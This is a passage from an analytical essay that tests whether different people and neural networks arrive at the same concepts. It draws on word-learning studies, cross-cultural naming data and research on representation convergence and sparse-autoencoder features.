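The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed another geometrical account of concepts. In his theory, a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, taste and texture (Bradley and Theilman 2018, *Cognition, Convexity, and Category Theory*). The concept of a banana covers a range of yellows and greens, some tastes and some textures. Gärdenfors expects such regions to be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If a yellow fruit and a greenish one both count as bananas, so does one of an intermediate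 colour. Bradley and Theilman leave open whether all concepts are convex regions.

Massimo Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, Conceptual Spaces, and the Meeting of Minds*, used convexity to argue that people who start with different concepts can communicate successfully. Suppose Alice thinks of a shade of grey and describes it, Bob forms an idea of the shade and describes it back, and Alice interprets his description. The exchange takes each point in her space of shades to a point in the same space. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one point ends up where it began if the space is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, and if small changes in the first shade produce only small changes in the last. Warglien and Gärdenfors interpret such a fixed point as a meeting of minds.

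This guarantee can fail without convexity. For example, an exchange that rotates a ring by a third of a turn moves every point, though the same rotation of a full disc leaves the centre in place.

But the theorem guarantees very little agreement. Suppose shades run from 0 (black) to 10 (white), and Bob understands "dark" as light and "light" as dark, so he takes a shade of x to be 10 − x. If we compare Alice's shade directly with Bob's, they agree only about medium grey, at 5. If Bob also reverses the shades when he describes them back, every shade returns to Alice as she sent it, so every point is fixed and she has no sign that Bob imagines white when she thinks of black. Fixed points therefore show that a conversation is stable, but they don't show that the two people have the same concepts.

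Whether a region is convex also depends on the features used to describe things. The petals up to 2 cm long form a convex region if the axes are length and width, but not if they are area and proportions (length divided by width), which Bob might have used for the irises. A petal 2 cm long and 2 cm wide has an area of 4 cm² and proportions of 1, while one 2 cm long and 1 cm wide has an area of 2 cm² and proportions of 2. The point halfway between them, with an area of 3 cm² and proportions of 1.5, is a petal about 2.12 cm long, which is outside the region. Wentworth and Lorell's independence condition depends on the choice of features in the same way, so requiring convexity doesn't remove their need for shared features.

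### What each route assumes

Concepts can be matched by their relations without shared features or agreement about probabilities, but only if Alice and Bob have many of the same concepts and judge similarity in roughly the same respects. If Alice compares animals by ancestry and Bob compares them by diet, her concept of a panda will be close to her concept of a bear, while his will be closer to his concept of a cow. Fodor and Lepore argue against Churchland's theory on these grounds, since similarity is always similarity in some respect, and changing the respect changes the distances between concepts. Matching by relations therefore partly reintroduces the need for common features, in the form of common standards of similarity.

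The two approaches also support different conclusions. The proof about natural latents limits the mismatch between two labels, and it can apply to one label even if everything else in the two minds differs. A relational match only shows which concepts correspond. If Alice calls men tall from 180 cm and Bob from 190 cm, their concepts correspond because both are the opposite of "short", but they disagree about every man in between.

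A good relational match also doesn't prove that the paired concepts are about the same thing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. A person there and her double on Earth would have the same relations among their concepts, so ABSURDIST would pair "water" with "water". Putnam held that the word means different things on the two planets. Natural latents based on how the liquids look and taste wouldn't distinguish them either. But if Alice and Bob also predicted chemical tests and expected different results, the proof would no longer apply.

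To translate between two minds, one could combine the two approaches. If Alice and Bob share some observables, natural latents could supply a few reliable pairs of matching concepts, and the relations among the remaining concepts could extend the match. Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations suggest that even one such pair would help, but nobody has yet proved a bound on the errors in the extended match.

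## Do people's concepts match one another?

Wentworth and Lorell's case that concepts converge begins with people. Children learn words quickly and strangers can usually understand each other, so it seems that people share most of their concepts before they share words for them. Psychologists, biologists and linguists have gathered evidence that bears on this premise while studying other questions. They didn't measure mediation or redundancy, so their results can't show that the concepts people share are natural latents.

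### Learning a word from three examples

A reader asked Wentworth how a baby who sees Fido and hears "Dog!" knows that the word doesn't mean Fido, or animals in general. Wentworth had no answer, but *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) had already proposed one. It suggests that a learner treats the examples as a random sample of the things the word covers. If "fep" means any dog, it would be a strange coincidence for the first three feps all to be Dalmatians. If a category has K members, the probability of drawing n particular examples from it is 1/Kⁿ, so each further example favours the smallest category that fits them all.

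Suppose a learner knows of 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and initially thinks a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". Any particular Dalmatian is 10 times as likely to be the example if the word means "Dalmatian", so after one example the learner still favours "dog" by 2 to 1. Three Dalmatian examples are 1,000 times as likely if the word means "Dalmatian", so after three the learner favours "Dalmatian" by 50 to 1, although "dog" still fits them all.

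Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 adults, who helped a puppet that spoke an unknown language. The adults saw photographs of one or three feps and picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. In a later experiment, 36 three- and four-year-olds answered yes or no about toys. The figures in the table are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, though the example given is dogs. The children saw terriers instead of Dalmatians.

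| Examples of the new word | Adults who accepted other breeds | Adults who accepted other animals | Children who accepted other breeds | Children who accepted other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The children who saw only one toy heard its name three times, as often as those who saw three toys. So the children's guesses narrowed because of the number of different terriers they saw, not how often they heard the word with a terrier in view.

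Later experimenters disagreed about the cause of the narrowing. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning words in space and time*, found that it depended on whether the examples appeared together or one after another, and explained it by attention and memory. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) replicated the effect under both conditions with 511 people online. Lewis and Frank (2018) also concluded that the timing doesn't matter, but that the order of the trials does. Evidence on children's development also conflicts with the model. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Bayesian noun generalization in 3- to 5-year-old children*, found that children who knew more about the categories generalised more broadly from several narrow examples, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

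This dispute is about how learners choose among nested categories. Both sides assume the learner has something like Dalmatian, dog and animal to choose from.

### Few candidates, or shared expectations?

As with the counting argument, fast learning in Xu and Tenenbaum's model requires the learner to share strong expectations with her teachers, but it doesn't require a short list of candidate meanings. A learner who thought every collection of objects equally likely to be a word's meaning would settle on the smallest one that fits, which contains only the examples, and would never apply the word to anything new. She has to favour some meanings, but there can be many of them. Picking one of 32,768 equally likely meanings takes only 15 bits of information, and a speaker who clearly names one dog rules out every meaning that doesn't include that dog.

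Xu and Tenenbaum based their learner's expectations on similarity ratings from the adults in the experiment. A program used these ratings to group the objects into a tree of nested clusters. Each cluster became a possible meaning, and the more clearly it stood out from its surroundings, the more initial probability it received. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the initial probability of the everyday categories "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten. The same change didn't improve the correlation with the children's choices, which was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with it.

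The good fit supports the idea that words attach to clusters of similar things. But Xu and Tenenbaum used one tree for everybody, so they assumed that learners have the same candidate concepts. They call the single tree a simplification, and suspect that the children's trees were different or less stable, since the children accepted fewer animals than the adults did after seeing three kinds of animal. The clusters also didn't always match words. For example, the trucks barely stood out from a slightly larger cluster that included a school bus.

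Three-year-olds already know many words, which may have shaped their clusters, so babies provide better evidence about concepts before words. In 1993 Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed three- and four-month-olds pictures of cats or of dogs, then measured how long they looked at new pictures. Babies who had seen cats looked longer at a dog than at another cat, which suggests they had grouped the cats together and noticed the dog was different. Babies who had seen dogs didn't show the same preference for a cat. Dogs vary more in appearance, so a cat probably fell within the range the babies had come to expect. Babies can evidently form a category without a word for it, but its limits depend on the examples they have seen and may differ from the ones adults use.

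### How often does a scene make a word clear?

Experimenters make it obvious what they are naming, but parents often don't. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 325 hours of speech from the homes of 19 American children aged 5 to 36 months, who wore head-mounted cameras. They used CLIP, a neural network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each utterance matched what the child could see. On average, only 12.6% of adults' utterances reached the threshold for a good match. The share was around 16% in some families and 8% in others.

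To check CLIP's scores, Tan and colleagues gave people an utterance and four pictures, or a picture and four utterances, and asked which went together. People were right more often when the score was higher, and about half the time near the threshold. Tan and colleagues may have missed some useful occasions, because CLIP gave low scores to some pairs that people could match and because they used only pictures from the moment of speaking. But a good match doesn't make a word's meaning clear. A child who sees a green chair and hears a sentence about it still has to work out which word means the chair.

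Even adults, who already have the concepts, often can't tell from an ordinary scene which word a parent is using. *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Johnson and Suanda, 2025) describes a 2011 experiment in which Tamara Medina and colleagues showed adults muted videos of parents talking to children, with a beep in place of one word. When the word was a common noun, only 17% of viewers guessed it. Viewers did no better after several unclear scenes for the same word than after one, unless they also saw a clear scene.

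Schoener and colleagues asked whether people learn something from unclear scenes even when they can't identify the word. For each of eight ordinary nouns, such as "apple", they showed adults nine pages from children's picture books. The text on each page had contained the noun, but the researchers had removed it and put an invented word above the picture. The adults then chose which of two new pages was more likely to go with the invented word, and guessed the noun it stood for. In the harder of two experiments, the researchers used only pages from which nobody in an earlier test had guessed the noun. Participants identified the noun 29% of the time. When they got it wrong, they chose the right page 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

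A learner can get roughly the right meaning of a word from a few encounters, but learning its exact meaning may take years. Schoener and colleagues cite evidence that children's understanding of the word "bottle" doesn't become adult-like until early adolescence. Children may well have a concept of a typical bottle before they hear the word, as Wentworth and Lorell suppose, but their slow progress suggests that they learn much about the category's boundaries from how other people use the word.

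### How many concepts of a finch?

People who use a word the same way may still think about the thing differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the variants of common concepts. They assigned each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or one politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so carelessness explains only a small part of the differences between them.

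Marti and colleagues then looked for clusters of people who answered alike, using a model biased toward few clusters. Before the answers are taken into account, each person's chance of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the cluster's size, and their chance of starting a new one is small. The model adds a cluster only if people's answers differ from one another by more than each person's own inconsistency would explain.

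A sample will miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. It uses the number of very small clusters. Suppose 90 people fall into 10 clusters, of which four contain one person and two contain two people. The simplest version of the formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen variants, making 14 in all.

| | Animals | Politicians |
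|---|---|---|
| Variants of each concept among about 100 people | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Chance that two people share a variant | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

Estimates for the whole population ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per concept and were higher for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, and their answers formed a similar number of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

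Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. For most questions they guessed about two-thirds, whatever the true figure was. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared typically thought they were in the majority. Their guesses rose only when more than about 80% of people agreed.

How much this counts against shared concepts depends on what "concept" means. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will probably still call the same birds penguins, so each person's label determines the other's. Marti and colleagues measured how people relate animals to one another. Their result is a reason for caution about matching concepts by their relations, but it provides little evidence about whether people's cluster labels agree.

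The model may also exaggerate the number of distinct variants. Like the mixture models in the iris test, it treats the answers within a cluster as independent. But people might differ by degrees, for instance in how much weight they give to where an animal lives. Their answers would then vary together, and the model would have to split a continuous range into several clusters. People can also broadly agree even if there are many variants. If 83% of people have the same variant, two people picked at random will both have it 69% of the time, however many rare variants there are.

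Marti and colleagues report an "intersubject reliability" that averages 50% and ranges from 33% to 62%, and say this means that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers and the rest choose the other, two people will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 50%. The 33% figure must therefore come from a stricter measure than the plain rate of agreement.

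Other evidence shows more agreement between people. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013), 16 people arranged pictures of objects by similarity. Of the 120 pairs of people, 118 had arrangements that were positively correlated beyond what chance would explain. One outlier arranged the objects by shape rather than by kind. A correlation above zero is a low standard, so this doesn't contradict Marti and colleagues. People's similarity judgements can have a lot in common and still differ more than people expect.

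People may not need exactly matching concepts to converse. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov found that people differ over which objects are cups and which are bowls, and that they disagree more about odd cases than about typical ones. Two people can talk about cups for years without meeting an object that reveals the difference. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) likewise argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concept. Successful communication is therefore good evidence that people agree about typical cases, but much weaker evidence that they agree about odd ones.

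### Names for birds and plants

Most people in these experiments spoke the same language and lived in the same country, so they could have learned their concepts from each other. Comparisons between distant societies reduce this problem. Biological species are a promising place to look for agreement, because interbreeding keeps members of a species alike and there are usually gaps between species.

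The biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, distinguished 137 species in one area. The people who lived there had 136 names for them and confused only two inconspicuous warblers. In the 1960s Jared Diamond found that the Fore, another people of New Guinea, had 110 names for 120 local bird species, and that most of the names matched exactly one species.

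Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven made a similar comparison for plants with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. In 1966 they reported that only about a third of 200 Tzeltal names matched a botanical species. By 1974 they better understood how people used the names, and put the figure at about 60% of 471. Most of the other names covered several species, and only 17 divided a species into parts. The change shows how much such a count can depend on the researchers' grasp of the language.

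This is some of the best evidence that different people find the same clusters without learning them from one another. It also fits Kuroda and colleagues' result that different clustering methods agree on a cluster if it is separate enough from everything else. In any one valley, the gaps between species are often wide, because many of a species' closest relatives live elsewhere.

However, villagers and zoologists have the same kind of eyes, ears and brain. Birds may be an especially easy case, since many of them recognise their own species by plumage and song, which people can also see and hear. In the 1980s the anthropologist James Boster asked American students who knew nothing about South American birds to sort preserved specimens. The students' groups resembled those made by scientists and by Jivaroan peoples who live among the birds. Shared senses and real differences between the birds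 can explain this result more easily than shared culture can.

People agree less about larger groups. In 1967 the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer reported that the Kalam of New Guinea group bats with birds but exclude the cassowary, a large bird that can't fly. People also differ in how specifically they usually name things. Berlin found that the most important Tzeltal plant names are about as specific as "oak" or "pine", whereas the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that American students treated "tree" as the everyday category. A learner who assumed that a new word names an everyday category would therefore make a different first guess in each place.

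People's needs also affect which clusters get names. The anthropologist Eugene Hunn found that Tzeltal speakers distinguish many kinds of caterpillar, including some they eat and some that damage their crops, but mostly use one name for adult butterflies. The butterflies belong to as many species as the caterpillars do, so clear clusters in the world aren't enough to produce separate words. They may still be enough to produce separate concepts, since a person can notice that two butterflies are of different kinds without having names for them.

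Matching names also don't show that species meet the naturality conditions. The Fore and Diamond could agree on which birds belong to a species even if wing length and weight vary together within it, as they do in robins.

### The same containers under different names

Artefacts are a harder case, because manufacturers can make almost any intermediate shape. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues showed photographs of 60 containers, such as bottles, jars and tubs, to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Some participants named the objects, and others sorted them by similarity. Speakers of the three languages sorted the containers in much the same way but named them very differently. The table counts each container under the name that speakers used most often for it.

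| Language | Names in use | Containers with the commonest name | Entropy of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 19 ("jar") | 2.25 bits |
| Spanish | 15 | 28 ("frasco") | 2.85 bits |
| Mandarin | 5 | 40 ("ping") | 1.48 bits |

The entropies limit how well anyone could translate the names. A Mandarin name carries at most 1.48 bits about the English one, so at least 2.25 − 1.48 = 0.77 bits of uncertainty remain, even for a perfect translator who can't see the container. For the Spanish name, at least 1.37 bits remain. These words are far from equivalent by the test of whether each label determines the other.

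The similar sorting suggests that speakers differ in the words they use and not in how they see the objects. Malt and colleagues think much of this difference comes from each language's history, because speakers name a new container after an older one it resembles, then extend the name again to something that resembles the new one. After several such steps, the things that share a name may have little else in common.

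This evidence doesn't refute Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which is about latents inside an agent's model. A Mandarin speaker can have separate concepts of jars and bottles and use "ping" for both. But the evidence counts against a simple version of their proposal about words. If everyday nouns attached only to clusters that any learner would find, we would expect speakers who agree about the similarities to draw the boundaries in the same places. So in at least one of the three languages, and probably in all of them, the nouns for containers don't attach only to such clusters.

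The result also limits what one can infer from agreement within a language. Two English speakers may agree about which things are jars because they grew up with the same packaging and the same names for it. They could agree even if the lid, the opening and the width of a jar didn't form a natural cluster.

### Word meanings in 41 languages

Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan made a much broader comparison in 2020, using 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They worked with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. To compare a word with its translation, they took the word's closest neighbours in one language, translated them, and checked how close they were to the translated word in the other language. They then repeated this in the opposite direction.

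Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best in meaning across languages, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Word meanings were more similar between languages that were historically related, or whose speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

Thompson and colleagues measured which words appear together in texts, not which things people apply them to. Farmers in India and Texas could agree perfectly about which animals are cows even if their words for "cow" appear alongside quite different words. The poor result for natural kinds is therefore compatible with the close match that Berlin and Diamond found for names of species, and it need not count against an account that starts from clusters such as birds and trees.

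The good result for numbers is equally hard to count as evidence for the account. The closest neighbours of "seven" are other number words, which have the same order in every language that counts in the usual way. Kinship words also form a small system in which each term has a fixed relation to the others. Two languages can match closely in such systems even if their speakers haven't found any cluster of similar things. Family relations also depend on human reproduction, which is the same for everyone, so a learner with a different biology might have no use for them.

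The effect of geography and history is the clearest sign that people get some of their shared meanings from one another. But neighbouring peoples may also see the same plants and use the same tools, so Thompson and colleagues' comparison can't fully separate the influence of culture from that of the surroundings.

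## Do neural networks arrive at the same concepts?

People all have human brains, so agreement between them can't show that other kinds of learners would find the same concepts. Artificial neural networks allow a better test, because researchers can vary their design and training data and inspect everything inside them. Wentworth and Lorell think the existing results support their view. They write that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations", citing a 2024 comparison of vision and language models and successes in combining parts of separately trained networks.

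Such results can support claims of different strength. Two networks have similar geometry if they treat the same inputs as alike. They have matching concepts if, for example, something that responds to dogs in one network has a counterpart in the other. Those concepts are natural latents only if they meet the mediation and redundancy conditions. Similar geometry isn't enough to tell which concepts match, because rotating all of a network's internal vectors together changes the direction that stands for "dog" but leaves every distance the same. Matching concepts needn't be natural latents either, as with the things that Alice and Bob would both save from a burning house.

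### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn more tasks, whether they learn from pictures, text or something else. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things; in this analogy, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event.

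Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Each model turns its input into a vector, and similar inputs get nearby vectors. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of picture-caption pairs that appear in both lists, averaged over all the pictures. Random lists would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, this compares relations within each network and ignores what the individual numbers in the vectors mean.

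The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another, and found that those that could do more visual tasks had more similar representations. But the best score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level but means the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

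They also proved that representations would converge in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one possible picture and one possible caption. They considered learners that train by judging which observations occur close together. The ideal learner of this kind gives two events a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If thunder and lightning each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, this is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Pictures in this world occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions end up with the same similarities.

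Like the theorem about natural latents, this proof assumes that the learners agree about probabilities. But it establishes only how similar whole events are to one another, and doesn't pick out a concept such as "storm". Real pictures and captions also don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph.

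### Does the trend survive better controls?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why large networks can look more alike than they are. Large networks use longer vectors, and many measures of similarity give long vectors high scores even if they consist of unrelated random numbers. Large networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 32-layer networks allow 1,024, so the larger pair has more chances to score high by luck.

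Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly pairing pictures with the wrong captions at random and recording the highest score each time. If t is the score that only 5% of these shuffled pairings exceed, a real score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's ability. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities of all pairs of items at once, and Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other.

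| Measure of agreement | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines Huh and colleagues' hypothesis without refuting it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only on the neighbour measure. Still, correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are consistent with a weak trend in the overall geometry.

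*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items in each network, then counts the links that two networks share. Agreement on these links also increased with network size, and its correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

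However, the new measure is less global than it sounds. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the links in the set. A strong correlation with the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising.

You and colleagues then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour according to how much the two networks disagreed about its distance. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value when a 10% disagreement reduced the credit by 9%, and 39% when the same disagreement reduced it by 61%. Both figures would fit an average disagreement of roughly 17%. Even unrelated networks might not differ by much more than that, because an item's neighbours often lie at similar distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Larger networks also lost more of their advantage over smaller ones as the penalty increased.

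### How fine is the agreement?

A collection of 1,024 pictures contains few close matches for any one of them. The nearest neighbours of a car might be the other vehicles, and two networks could easily agree about those. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. A vision model could now find another car in the same pose while a language model found a caption about the same make of car, so the two could disagree even though both choices were reasonable.

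The score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The larger collection can't fully explain the drop, because two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would produce, so the vision and language models have something in common, but they share hardly any close neighbours.

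Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if each neighbour list always held 1% of the items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is agreement about broad groups.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported had continued in newer language models. It had not continued on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less well than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two measures of basic language ability. The tests used a fixed set of vision models, so agreement might still increase if both kinds of model improved together.

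Huh and colleagues suggested that captions limit agreement between vision and language models by leaving out information, and found that longer captions helped. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet. The benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Even then, the correlation between a vision model's distances and a language model's was only 51% to 58% as high as the correlation between two vision models' distances.

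This is a serious problem for the idea of a single shared representation, but a smaller one for Wentworth and Lorell, because two networks can have equivalent labels for cars without agreeing about which cars are most alike. When Koepke and colleagues averaged each ImageNet class into a single point, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. But this calculation uses human classes, so it doesn't show that either network would have grouped the images that way on its own. Agreement was also highest when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each network, which might be enough to separate animals from vehicles but probably not spaniels from terriers.

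Wentworth and Lorell's other evidence comes from hybrid networks. Researchers have joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, and the result often works well. They can also merge the weights of some networks with the same design. But the connecting layer usually needs training, so it may do part of the translation itself. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks remained compatible in behaviour although their internal representations didn't align.

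Philosophers have questioned what these scores could prove. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. In the earlier example of ships photographed only at sea, a representation that correlates with ships also correlates with the sea. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align, but rejects the inference that they are converging on reality.

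### Translating between text models

Better evidence of shared geometry comes from models that all process text. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and search engines use such vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Vectors from different models usually can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program called vec2vec to translate vectors between two models. The training data were one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for another million, with no passage in both sets.

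The program converts vectors from either model into a common format, and from there into either model's own format. Its training encourages four things:

- A second program can't tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector that goes into the common format and back to its own model comes back unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's format and back also returns to where it started.
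- Passages that are similar before translation are still similar afterwards.

In the main test, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector from one model to another, then checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors in the second model was the one for the same passage. The table leaves out pairs of text models that were both built on the network BERT, because their vectors matched at least 99% of the time in this test without any translation.

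| Passages | Models | Candidates | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, as in training | Text models on different underlying networks | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | The same | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | The same | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia text | A text model and CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, but this test used only its text vectors, so it doesn't show that the method can translate between pictures and words.

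The high scores for Wikipedia text are impressive, because Gromov–Wasserstein alignment found almost no correct matches on the same task. But vec2vec was fragile. In one test, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the requirement to preserve similarities or the round trip between models. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, accuracy was 1%. Training was also unstable, so they made several attempts for each pair of models and kept the best.

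Finding the right passage also doesn't show that any single concept matches. Jha and colleagues came closer to testing this by looking up the disease names nearest to each translated medical record. When the translation was between models built on different underlying networks, at least one of the ten nearest names was correct for 9% to 36% of records. When the records and the names came from the same model, the figure was 76% to 100%. The translation preserved some information about diseases but lost much of it.

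### One network, several lists of features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find individual concepts in a neural network. An SAE is a smaller network that learns a long list of patterns and describes the larger network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Researchers call these patterns features, although they are parts of the network's model and not observables. Some hoped that SAEs would recover the one correct list of a network's concepts.

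Sharing concepts requires more than shared geometry. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) separates the hypothesis that all data come from a common hidden space from the further hypothesis that each observation uses only a few of its dimensions. The first doesn't determine how to rotate the space, but the second could, by favouring directions that are inactive for most observations. SAEs are trained to find such directions.

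Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same network, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the matching with the greatest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the network's activity from it.

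In a small language model called Pythia, 42% of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. People could still make sense of many of these features. For instance, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, but its closest counterpart in another SAE responded to punctuation marks.

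The share depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. It rose with longer training and fell with longer lists of features. Older kinds of SAE were more consistent, and earlier studies of small ones had found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many solutions in which training can get stuck, as the EM algorithm can when it looks for clusters. They also suspect that there are several useful ways to divide a network's activity into categories, which can themselves be divided further. Researchers were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* appeared.

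Both of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs describe the same network, so their disagreement is not evidence against convergence between networks. But it does make convergence harder to test, because a mismatch between the SAE features of two networks might come from the SAEs. Researchers also can't assume that a feature for dogs is the network's own concept of a dog. Features that recur across many SAEs are better candidates for the network's concepts, though they may recur only because they are easy for SAEs to find.

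### Do language models sort things as people do?

Another approach compares a network's clusters with human categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 40 language models. They took the human categories from classic psychological studies of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. They divided each model's word vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings.

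The average score was about 0.45 when Shani and colleagues used the fixed vector that a model stores for each word, and about 0.55 when they chose the best of each model's later layers. BERT-large, with 340 million adjustable weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size.

These scores are well above chance but far from equivalence. With ten equally common categories and ten equally common clusters, a score of 0.55 would mean that knowing an item's cluster leaves about 1.5 of the 3.3 bits of uncertainty about its category, ignoring the correction for chance. In the iris test, only 0.222 of 1.57 bits remained. However, Shani and colleagues used k-means, and another clustering method might have found human categories that k-means missed.

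The models also matched people poorly on how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, for example, but the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. These correlations are for the fixed word vectors, so we can infer little from them about the deeper layers. Like people's different ideas of a penguin, they also aren't strong evidence against shared labels.

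The agreement between models and people isn't independent evidence of convergence either. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up human categories from how people use words. A vision model trained only on unlabelled pictures would be a cleaner comparison, though people would still have chosen what to photograph.

### How to measure naturality inside a network

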